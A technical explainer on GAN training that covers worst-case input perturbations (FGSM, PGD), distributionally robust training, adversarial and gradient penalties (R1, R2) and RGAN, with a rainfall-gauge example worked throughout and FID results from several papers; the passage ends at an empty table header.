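# Robust GAN training against worst-case perturbations, and GANs that generate outliers for data augmentation

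## What do "worst case" and "outlier" mean for a GAN?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce synthetic data. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples. The other, the discriminator, scores samples as real or generated, and its scores guide the generator's training. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

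Most work on GANs aims to generate typical samples, such as a convincing face. Researchers who study bad cases have taken two approaches. Robust training exposes a GAN to the small input changes that most harm its performance. Outlier generation builds a GAN whose output includes rare or strange points, which are then added to another model's training data.

A rainfall record helps distinguish the terms. Suppose two gauges, A and B, stand a few kilometres apart, and each row of the record holds their daily totals in millimetres. Most rows look like (0, 0) or (22, 8). One row is (212, 195), from the largest storm ever measured there. Another row is (212, 0), from a dry day when gauge A jammed.

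### The GAN game

Write G for the generator, D for the discriminator and z for the latent noise, a random vector that usually follows a Gaussian distribution. G(z) is then a synthetic row of rainfall, and D(x) is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that row x is real. Both networks train on one objective:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real rows in the first term and over noise in the second. V is high when the discriminator distinguishes real rows from generated ones well.

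A training round starts with a batch of real rows and a batch of noise vectors. The generator turns the noise into synthetic rows, and the discriminator's weights take a small step to raise V. The generator then turns fresh noise into synthetic rows, and its weights take a small step to lower V. This second step uses no real rows, so the generator learns about rainfall only through the discriminator's gradient. Early in training, when the discriminator rejects synthetic rows with near certainty, log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient.

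For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. At a point where the real data have density a and the generated data density b, the objective contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D), which peaks at D = a/(a + b). So

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If real data are three times as dense as generated data around (22, 8), the score there is 0.75. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, which makes D* equal to ½ everywhere.

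The proof lets G and D be any functions. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that the convexity behind the proof is missing in that case. Gradient descent may not converge. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a two-variable example in which one player changes x to lower the product xy while the other changes y to raise it, so x and y circle the solution at (0, 0) without reaching it.

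The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few kinds of good sample and drops the rest. Salimans and colleagues attribute it to the discriminator judging samples one at a time. Its gradients can push many different outputs toward the point it currently scores as most realistic, and nothing in them pushes the outputs apart. A collapsed rainfall generator might produce only drizzle, and each row would look fine by itself. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls collapse "the central concern with adversarial training".

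Another weakness lies in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose that every real day brings exactly 10 mm and the generator always produces 10 + t. For any t other than zero the two distributions do not overlap, and the divergence is log 2 whether t is 1 or 100, so the generator has no slope to follow. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here that distance is |t|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. A duality theorem makes it computable:

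W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The maximum is taken over functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that the values of f at two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator takes the place of f, so it outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the Lipschitz limit by clipping every weight to a small range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Many later designs use a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes large discriminator gradients.

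The same paper argued that training the discriminator to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. This claim was too strong, because a real network only approximates the best f. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists mode collapse among the problems that the Wasserstein objective does not solve.

### Image scores, and where GANs are now

Most GAN experiments use images, and they usually report one of two numbers. Both rely on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed, is

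IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where p(y|x) holds Inception's label probabilities for one generated image, p(y) is their average over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first from the second. Confident labels on each image and varied labels across the set both raise the score. A generator that makes two kinds of object, unmistakably and equally often, scores 2; one that has collapsed to a single image scores 1. Real images never enter the formula.

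The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) brings them in. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, read off a late layer, and summarized each set by its mean (mᵣ and m) and its covariance matrix (Cᵣ and C):

FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C·Cᵣ)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so means of 10 and 11 with standard deviations of 5 and 3 give 1 + 4 = 5. Lower scores are better. A GAN that Heusel and colleagues trained on celebrity faces scored 12.5. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) measured a recent GAN at 2.17 on a different collection of faces, though they also note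 growing criticism of FID for its bias toward ImageNet.

FID detects large-scale contamination. When Heusel and colleagues replaced a quarter, a half and then three quarters of the face photographs with unrelated ImageNet pictures, FID rose each time. But leaving out a handful of rare images barely changes the mean or covariance over 50,000 samples, so a low FID is weak evidence that a generator covers the tails.

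Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have overtaken GANs as the dominant method for image generation. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits their stable training and broad coverage of the data. Because the steps are slow, researchers now often use a discriminator to help turn a diffusion model into a generator that needs only one or a few steps. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a GAN of about 16 billion parameters made this way, which produces two seconds of 1280×720 video in a single step. GANs also remain the usual tool for generating rare data. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, lists fifteen methods that involve GANs and one that uses diffusion alone.

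### Worst-case perturbations

A worst-case perturbation is the change to an input, within a stated size limit, that hurts a model's objective most. A linear scorer shows how to find one. Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings at gauges A and B, and let the scorer flag gauge A as faulty whenever

s(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ − 10

is positive. The jammed row (212, 0) scores 202 and raises the flag. The record storm scores −188 and passes, as does the ordinary day (22, 8), at −4. Now allow an error of up to ε = 2 mm in each reading of that ordinary day.

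Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the model's loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. For a sound day, the loss grows with s, so the gradient points along the weights (1, −2) and its signs are (+, −). The perturbation moves the day to (24, 6) and raises the score to 2, so the model flags a good gauge. The logistic loss rises from 0.02 to 2.13. The score increases by 6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights and the largest shift possible within the limit. Random errors have a far weaker effect, since only this one of the four ways to add or subtract 2 mm at each gauge changes the classification, and the average shift over all four is zero.

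The shift grows with the number of inputs because each adds a small amount. Changes too faint to see can therefore alter the prediction of a classifier that takes thousands of pixels as input. On handwritten digits, with brightness ranging from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one FGSM step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Training on perturbed digits reduced this to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on an iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes smaller steps of size α, and after each one an operation Π returns the point to the nearest permitted position:

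xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

With α = 1.5 mm, the first step moves the rainfall day to (23.5, 6.5), where the score is 0.5. The second step overshoots to (25, 5), and Π projects it back to (24, 6). FGSM reached the same point in one step because a linear scorer has the same gradient direction everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient direction changes as the point moves, so the extra steps help.

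Adversarial training, which despite its name is not the GAN game, fits a model to such points. Its objective, for parameters θ, labels y and a set S of permitted perturbations, is

min over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If this value is close to zero, no permitted perturbation can fool the model. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

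### Moving the whole distribution

The limit need not apply to each point separately. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let an imagined adversary replace the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P in a Wasserstein ball around it:

min over θ: sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }

Here ℓ is the loss on a data point Z, sup means the largest attainable value, and W measures the average squared distance that mass moves. The radius ρ is the upper limit on that average. With ρ = 4 and a hundred days of data, the adversary can shift every day's rainfall by 2 mm, or shift one day's by 20 mm and leave the rest unchanged. The ball also contains distributions with days wetter than any in the record, which a method that only reweights past days cannot produce.

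For deep networks this problem is intractable at an arbitrary radius. Sinha and colleagues therefore put a price γ on distance instead of a cap:

φ(z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² }

Each data point z₀ moves to the point where the rise in loss most exceeds the penalty for moving, and the model then trains on the moved point. If the loss is the score s itself, the best move is the weight vector divided by 2γ, so γ = ½ moves (22, 8) to (23, 6). This raises the score by 5, from −4 to 1, with a penalty of 2.5. At γ = 1 the move is half as long and the day still passes, with a score of −1.5. The gauge with the larger weight moves more, whereas FGSM shifted both gauges equally.

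A duality result links the two versions. The worst loss inside the ball equals the minimum of γρ + E[φ] over γ ≥ 0. For the single day above, with ρ = 5, the minimum is at γ = ½ and equals 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, the same score that the penalized move reached.

If the loss is smooth enough that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the penalty weight γ is larger than L, the search for z has a single peak, which plain gradient ascent finds. Sinha and colleagues can then compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss that also holds, with high probability, for unseen data. But a large γ keeps the perturbations small. Against large perturbations, the method becomes a heuristic like the others, and it performed worse than them in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. *Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalized form to GANs, where real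 samples, generated samples and latent noise can all be perturbed.

### Four kinds of point

All these perturbations start from an existing data point. An outlier is any point far from most of the data, however it was produced.

| Kind of point | Rainfall example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially perturbed point | (24, 6), moved from (22, 8) | A search for the change that most raises a model's loss |
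| Tail event | (212, 195), the record storm | A genuine but rare draw from the data distribution |
| Contamination | (212, 0), the jammed gauge | A fault that put a false row into the training data |
| Out-of-distribution sample | (40, 38), snow depths sent to a rainfall model | A source outside the model's training distribution |

The size of a reading is not enough to classify it. The perturbed day is the most ordinary row in the table, and 40 mm of rain would not be unusual. The storm and the fault give the same reading on gauge A, so only gauge B can distinguish them. The labels also depend on circumstances. A jammed reading is contamination if it enters the training set and an out-of-distribution sample if it reaches a finished model. The point (24, 6) is adversarial only with respect to one scorer, and it may be an ordinary wet day if that scorer's weights change.

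The training data for a flood model should exclude the jammed reading but keep the storm, which may be the most valuable row. Gu and colleagues observe that generators already tend to favour the dense middle of the data and represent extremes poorly. A training method that discounts every distant row would remove both the jammed reading and the storm.

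## Why does a discriminator that resists small perturbations train a better generator?

The generator learns about real data only through the discriminator's gradient, which is a poor guide if a change too small to see can swing the discriminator's score. In *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) used a method from adversarial training to address this. They perturbed each generated sample in the way that most changed its score, and penalized the discriminator for the change. They proved that a robust discriminator smooths the generator's objective, and their GANs produced better images. Later systems mostly penalize the discriminator's gradient directly, which is almost equivalent for small perturbations.

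### Robustness in expectation

The theorems cover GAN losses of the form

V(G, D) = E[f(−D(x))] + E[f(D(G(z)))]

As before, the discriminator maximizes V and the generator minimizes it, but D is now an unbounded score. Choosing f(s) = −log(1 + e^(−s)) gives the original GAN loss, f(s) = s gives the Wasserstein loss, and a quadratic f gives the least-squares GAN loss. With the first two choices of f, a high score marks a sample as generated. This reverses the earlier convention, but flipping the sign of D doesn't change any of the results.

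Let J(G) be the value of V when the discriminator is the best possible one against G. This is the objective that the generator would face if the discriminator always trained to completion. Let u be any rule that moves each generated sample G(z) by at most d. A discriminator is robust in expectation if every such rule satisfies

E|D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + u(z))| < c

for some small tolerance c. Because this is an average, a few samples may change score sharply as long as most do not. The Lipschitz limit in a Wasserstein GAN is stricter, since it applies to every pair of points.

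Zhou and Krähenbühl's first theorem places this condition on the loss f(D(·)) instead of the score. It concludes that |J(G) − J(G + u)| < c, where G + u is the generator with shifted outputs. A small shift in the samples therefore changes the objective only slightly, even though the discriminator retrains after the shift. For the proof, let D₁ be the best discriminator against G and D₂ the best against G + u. Against G + u, D₁ can do no better than D₂, so

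J(G) − J(G + u) ≤ V(G, D₁) − V(G + u, D₁) = E[f(D₁(G(z))) − f(D₁(G(z) + u(z)))] < c

The real-data term is the same in both values of V, so it cancels. Repeating the argument with D₂ bounds the difference in the other direction. Both D₁ and D₂ must be robust, so in effect the theorem restricts the discriminator to a family of robust functions.

A companion theorem assumes that the score is robust. If f is concave and its slope never exceeds K, the loss changes by at most K times as much as the score, so the objective changes by less than Kc. The slope stays below 1 for the original loss and equals 1 for the Wasserstein loss. Zhou and Krähenbühl take K to be the average slope over the samples, not the maximum. That step can fail, because the average of a product may exceed the product of the averages. The original and Wasserstein losses are unaffected because their slopes never exceed 1, but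 the proof is incomplete for the least-squares loss, whose slope has no upper limit.

These results weaken one argument for the Wasserstein loss. Arjovsky and colleagues had given an example in which the original GAN objective jumps when the generator changes slightly. Zhou and Krähenbühl point out that this example depends on a discontinuous discriminator with infinitely large weights. If the generator and discriminator are both Lipschitz, the generator's objective is also Lipschitz under any loss with a bounded slope.

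To make a discriminator robust, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract a penalty from V, with weight L:

A(D, G) = E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ d of (D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v))² ]

If f is never positive, the discriminator D* that maximizes V − L·A satisfies

E|D*(G(z)) − D*(G(z) + u(z))| ≤ √(−2f(0)/L)

The proof compares D* with a discriminator that scores everything 0, which has no penalty and gives V = 2f(0). Because D* maximizes the penalized objective, V(G, D*) − L·A(D*, G) must be at least 2f(0). V is never positive, so L·A ≤ −2f(0). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average change in score is at most √A, and therefore at most √(−2f(0)/L). For the original loss, f(0) = −log 2 and the bound is about 1.18/√L, so quadrupling the weight L halves the bound.

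This bound assumes a fully trained discriminator and an exact search for the worst v, but the experiments alternate updates of the two networks and find v with one gradient step. The bound also cannot be substituted directly into the first theorem, because D₁ and D₂ in that theorem maximize V alone, while D* maximizes V − L·A, and the penalty changes when the generator changes.

A discriminator that gives every input the same score is perfectly robust, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so it cannot train the generator. The weight L has to be large enough to smooth the objective but small enough that the discriminator can still distinguish real samples from generated ones.

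### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced a GAN simple enough that every step has a formula. Suppose every real day has 0 mm of rain and the generator always produces t mm. The discriminator is D(x) = wx, with weight w. Under the linear (Wasserstein) loss, V = wt. If t is not 0, V can be made arbitrarily large by choosing w, so J is infinite and gives the generator no slope to follow.

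A perturbation of size d changes the score by |w|d, so the penalized objective is

wt − L·w²·d²

It peaks at w = t/(2Ld²), with value t²/(4Ld²). With L = 10 and d = 0.5, the peak value is t²/10, which is 0.9 at t = 3 and 0.1 at t = 1. The generator can now descend a smooth curve whose minimum is at the real data. A hard limit on the change in score, |w|d ≤ c, would instead give a peak value of c|t|/d, a multiple of the Wasserstein distance.

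The penalty theorem doesn't cover the linear loss, because f(s) = s takes positive values. The worst perturbation changes the score by t/(2Ld), which is 0.3 at t = 3 and grows with t, but the formula would give a bound of zero, implying no change, because f(0) = 0.

The original loss does satisfy the theorem. Without a penalty, its objective is −log 2 at every t other than 0, so it is as flat as in the earlier 10 mm example. With the same penalty as before, the best weight at t = 3 is about 0.21. The worst perturbation then changes the score by about 0.10, which is within the bound of 0.37.

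All these values assume a fully trained discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues studied what happens when both players learn together in small steps. With the linear loss and no penalty, this is the product game described earlier, and t and w circle the solution at a constant distance if the steps are infinitely small. If both players take simultaneous steps of size h, each step multiplies t² + w² by 1 + h², so t and w spiral outward. The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generated point reaches 0, and it pushes the point past 0.

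The penalty pulls w toward 0, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Under the linear loss, the rotation disappears once Ld² reaches 1. A stronger penalty slows training, and at Ld² = 2.5 the error shrinks only about a fifth as fast as at Ld² = 1. In Zhou and Krähenbühl's simulations, the penalized Dirac-GAN also converged, while a hard limit on robustness left it circling at a distance that depended on the limit. They did not have a convergence theorem for their penalty.

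### Image quality

For their main experiments, Zhou and Krähenbühl trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They tuned each combination of loss and regularizer separately. The FID scores on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Loss | No regularizer | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial penalty | Robust feature matching |
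|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |

The random noise is Gaussian and is added to the discriminator's inputs. The gradient penalty comes from WGAN-GP, a refinement of the Wasserstein GAN, and pulls the length of the discriminator's gradient toward 1 at points between real and generated samples. Robust feature matching is a stronger form of the adversarial penalty that penalizes changes in the many values of the discriminator's last hidden layer, not only in its final score.

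With the original loss, the adversarial penalty lowered FID by about 10 points and the gradient penalty by about 4. With the Wasserstein loss, the gradient penalty did better than the adversarial penalty. Only robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty under all three losses. On CelebA, the adversarial penalty beat the gradient penalty under all three losses, scoring 12.04 against 19.61 with the original one. But with the least-squares loss, plain noise beat the adversarial penalty, 14.06 to 15.60. Each result is a single score with no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

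In a broader test, Zhou and Krähenbühl checked whether robustness makes a GAN less sensitive to its settings. They drew 55 random setups on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, batch size, learning rate, layer type, layer width, activation function and normalization. In each setup they trained four models and ranked them by FID.

| | No regularizer | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Robust feature matching |
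|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times best | 1 | 6 | 11 | 37 |
| Times worst | 39 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Average rank | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

This is better evidence than the tuned scores, because a user rarely knows the best settings in advance. However, it supports only robust feature matching, because the simpler adversarial penalty was not among the four methods compared.

### From attacks to gradient penalties

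For a small perturbation v of a generated sample y, the discriminator's score is nearly linear:

D(y + v) − D(y) ≈ v · ∇D(y)

Among all v of length d, the one that points along the gradient gives the largest change, d‖∇D(y)‖. The rainfall scorer in the earlier example had the gradient (1, −2), whose length is 2.24, so moving a day by a total of 2 mm changes its score by at most 4.47. (The shift of 6 found earlier allowed 2 mm at each gauge, a looser limit.) Squaring the change and averaging over the samples gives

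A(D, G) ≈ d² · E‖∇D(G(z))‖²

So a small worst-case perturbation amounts to a penalty on the squared gradient. The perturbation size d and the weight L affect this penalty only through the product Ld², so halving d has the same effect as dividing L by four.

GAN researchers know the two versions of this penalty as R1 and R2:

R1 = (γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖² on real data

R2 = (γ/2) · E‖∇D(G(z))‖² on generated data

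Zhou and Krähenbühl attack generated samples, so their penalty approximates R2 with γ = 2Ld². The same attack on real samples would approximate R1.

These penalties began as an approximation to adding random noise. In *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017), Roth, Nowozin and colleagues wanted to blur the real and generated distributions with Gaussian noise so that the two would overlap. Adding sampled noise to high-dimensional data makes training estimates erratic, so they approximated its average effect with a Taylor expansion. The first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term involves the discriminator's curvature, which takes a lot of computation, but near the best discriminator the curvature contributions of the real and generated data cancel, leaving a weighted squared gradient. Mescheder and colleagues dropped the weights and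 penalized the gradient on each dataset separately, which produced R1 and R2.

They also proved that either penalty makes training converge at a steady rate if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. It still holds when real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, as photographs do. Ordinary GAN training on such data can circle the solution forever without reaching it.

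The penalty in WGAN-GP has no such guarantee. It pulls the gradient toward length 1, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator after the generator has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. In their tests on ImageNet and on high-resolution faces, unregularized GANs soon collapsed to a few outputs, while R1 kept training stable.

### Gradient penalties in current systems

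Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, built an image GAN called R3GAN around R1 and R2. It uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one instead of scoring the two separately. Under the usual loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, which can make them less varied. The paired comparison removes that shortcut, but Huang and colleagues proved that training with it does not always converge without a gradient penalty. With R1 or R2, it has the same local convergence guarantee as the usual loss.

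The local guarantee turned out to be too weak in practice. Huang and colleagues tested four combinations on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Loss and penalty | Kinds of image recovered | KL divergence from the even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, R1 only | Training diverged | — |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Training diverged | — |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
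| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

For the relativistic loss, varying the strength of R1 between 0.1 and 100 did not prevent the failure. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient exploded on the generated samples. Early in training, these samples lie far from the real data, so a penalty on real data alone does not stop the discriminator from becoming arbitrarily steep around them, and the generator learns from the gradient there. Zhou and Krähenbühl's theorems likewise require robustness around generated samples. In the same experiment, the two penalties made training stable under either loss, but only the relativistic loss recovered every kind of image.

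R3GAN scored an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of face photographs, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a much more elaborate design from 2019. Little of that gain came directly from the loss. In a series of shorter runs, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, which gave an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and modern network layers then reduced it to 7.05. They credit the stable loss with making the simpler architecture possible.

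#### When the exact penalty is too expensive

R1 requires a gradient of a gradient. One backward pass through the discriminator computes ∇D with respect to the input, and a second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Software for very large models often supports only the first pass. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem with adversarial post-training, the method behind their one-step video GAN. The discriminator alone had 8 billion parameters, and neither the system that splits the model across processors nor the fast attention code supported the second pass.

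They replaced the gradient with a difference between two scores:

(D(x) − D(x + noise))²

The noise is Gaussian and small. By the linear approximation, the average of this expression is the noise variance times ‖∇D(x)‖², so it acts as a scaled R1 penalty. Training remained stable with this penalty, but without it the discriminator's loss fell quickly to zero and the generator produced flat areas of colour.

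However, in n dimensions, a random perturbation changes the discriminator's output by a squared amount that is, on average, only 1/n of what the worst perturbation of the same length produces. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Multiplying by n corrects the average, but an estimate from one random draw still has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over a large batch reduces this error.

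In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the noise approximation to both R1 and R2 and divided by the variance, so the noise level no longer changes the penalty's strength. They computed the penalty on only a quarter of each batch and saw no loss of quality. Their one-step generator reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet. The generator also needed a term that keeps each output close to its input noise. The GAN loss does not determine which noise vector should become which image, so without this term the generator drifts among the possible pairings.

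Another way to avoid the second pass is to freeze most of the discriminator. *AgentGarten* (2026), which trains a fast video renderer, keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a small head on top of it. This allows exact R1 and R2 without differentiating through a backward pass or using random noise.

#### Discriminators with many scores

Many recent discriminators score each patch of an image separately. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) found R1 important for preventing such a discriminator from overfitting in one-step generation, but recommended a small weight because the many outputs can make the penalty extremely large. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) identified a different problem with the usual practice of averaging the scores and applying R1 to the average.

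Take two patches whose scores are 5x and −5x. Their average is always zero, so the pooled penalty is zero, yet each score is steep and each contributes to the loss. Li and colleagues instead average the squared gradients of the individual scores:

Jacobian R1 = (γ/2) · E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖∇Dᵢ(x)‖² ]

Here n is the number of scores. In the example, the average squared gradient is 25.

A separate backward pass for each score would be far too slow. Li and colleagues instead give every score a random sign, add the signed scores and compute the squared gradient of the sum. In the example, the result is 0 if the two signs agree and 100 if they differ. The average is 50, and dividing by the number of scores, two, gives the exact value of 25. One draw of signs per image therefore gives an unbiased estimate. The method still has to differentiate through a gradient.

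ROAD turns a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator using only a GAN loss. Li and colleagues trained it with four penalties and reported the best FID from each run:

| Penalty | FID |
|---|---|
| Jacobian R1 | 11.03 |
| R1 on the average score | 12.08 |
| R1 on the features of a frozen network | 13.65 |
| Noise approximation of R1 | 14.49 |

The noise approximation did worst, 2.4 points behind the exact penalty on the average score, but it may still be the only practical option for a model as large as the one Lin and colleagues trained. A gradient penalty is also not always enough. When Li and colleagues used an ordinary transformer as the trainable part of the discriminator, training collapsed despite R1, and they had to limit how strongly each of its layers could amplify a change.

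### Do explicit attacks still add anything?

An explicit attack can detect what a gradient penalty misses only if the perturbation is large enough that the discriminator's score is not linear over that distance. Suppose the score is flat within 1 mm of a sample and then rises by 10 for every further millimetre. The gradient at the sample is zero, so R2 is zero, but moving the sample by 2 mm can raise the score by 10. A one-step attack that starts at the sample also misses this rise because it has no gradient to follow, so the search has to start from a different point.

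Zhou and Krähenbühl's perturbations were probably too small for curvature to matter much. They set d to 0.05. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each between 0 and 1, that is about 0.0009 per value, less than a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. At this size, their penalty should behave much like R2. They compared it with the WGAN-GP penalty, which has a different target and applies at different points, so the better scores may come from those differences and not from the attack. They did not compare it with R2 itself, which would have settled the question.

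Their tests of other attacks also give little reason to search harder for the worst-case perturbation. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, but it gave a worse FID in all six combinations of loss and robust penalty. With the original loss and the adversarial penalty, the FID was 23.94 with FGSM and 26.00 with PGD.

The best case for explicit attacks comes from larger perturbations. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, used an attack to enforce the Lipschitz limit in a Wasserstein GAN. For each sample x, the method looks for the perturbation r that gives the steepest average slope, and the penalty is

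( |D(x) − D(x + r)| / ‖r‖ − 1 )²

whenever the slope exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Earlier researchers had tried the same penalty on random pairs of points and found that it worked only on toy data. Terjék argued that random pairs seldom come near the worst violation. His search starts from a random direction and improves it with one gradient step. On CIFAR-10 the length of r varied at random between 0.1 and 10, up to 200 times the length that Zhou and Krähenbühl used.

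With the attack, FID averaged 12.96 over ten runs, compared with 15.42 at the end of a run with a one-sided gradient penalty in the same code. The attack also worked with batch normalization, a common layer that makes each sample's score depend on the rest of its batch. With that layer in the discriminator, the best Inception Score was 8.71 with the attack and 6.29 with the WGAN-GP penalty. The gradient penalty did better on 1024×1024 face images, with an FID of 8.69 compared with 14.65 for the attack. Terjék noted that the face model's settings had been tuned for the gradient penalty, which may explain part of the gap.

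None of the recent systems described above searches for a worst-case perturbation, though such a search might suit the largest of them. An ordinary backward pass can find the worst direction, and training can then hold that direction fixed and penalize the difference between the two scores. Like the noise approximation, this method avoids computing a gradient of a gradient, but its estimate doesn't depend on a random draw. It requires one extra backward pass. Li and colleagues did not include such a penalty in their comparison, so it is unknown whether it would close the gap between the noise approximation and exact R1.

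## Which inputs should be perturbed: real data, generated data or latent noise?

Zhou and Krähenbühl perturbed only generated samples, while R1 makes the discriminator robust around real ones. The latent noise is a third candidate, since it is the generator's only input. RGAN, which Zhang and colleagues built on Sinha and colleagues' penalized objective, perturbs all three. In *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary GAN training already perturbs the generated samples, so only the real ones need added perturbations.

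### How RGAN works

Let D(x) again be the probability that x is real. Each training round draws a real sample x and a noise vector z, then searches for three directions, each of length 1:

| Direction | Added to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| r_z | Latent noise z | Makes the generator's output look as fake as possible |
| r_x | Real sample x | Makes the real sample look as fake as possible |
| r_g | Generated sample G(z) | Makes the generated sample look as real as possible |

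The first direction makes the generator's task harder, and the other two make the discriminator's task harder. Both networks then train on the original points and the moved ones. The generator's weights take a step to lower

log(1 − D(G(z))) + λ · log(1 − D(G(z + ε₁·r_z)))

and the discriminator's weights take a step to raise

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) + λ · [ log D(x + ε₂·r_x) + log(1 − D(G(z) + ε₂·r_g)) ]

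Suppose one noise vector produces the believable day (22, 8), but a slightly different vector produces (22, 90). The extra term in the generator's loss lets training correct the second output even if random sampling rarely reaches it. (The published pseudocode reverses the signs of the noise search and the discriminator's update, but the separate equations for the two networks match this description.)

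Zhang and colleagues tried several values of each setting and chose λ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.01 for the noise and ε₂ = 4 for the images. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in GANs, a perturbation of length 4 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.07, or nine brightness steps out of 255. That is at least 40 times as large as the perturbation Zhou and Krähenbühl used. The noise perturbation is much smaller. A Gaussian vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10, so ε₁ moves it by a thousandth of its length.

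RGAN's method starts from a Wasserstein ball, but its algorithm moves every point by exactly ε₁ or ε₂, as in ordinary adversarial training. In Sinha and colleagues' version, the adversary is penalized for distance and can move some points much further than others. RGAN's search keeps that penalty but also fixes every direction at length 1, so the penalty is the same for all candidates and has no effect.

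### Which perturbation helped most

On CIFAR-10, RGAN lowered the FID of a WGAN-GP with a residual network from 22.19 to 19.79. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, FID fell from 42.60 to 39.62. Zhang and colleagues then switched the parts of the method on and off in four GANs. DCGAN is an early convolutional design, and BWGAN is a Wasserstein GAN that measures distance differently. The CIFAR-10 Inception Scores were:

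| Training | WGAN-GP | WGAN-GP, residual network | DCGAN | BWGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
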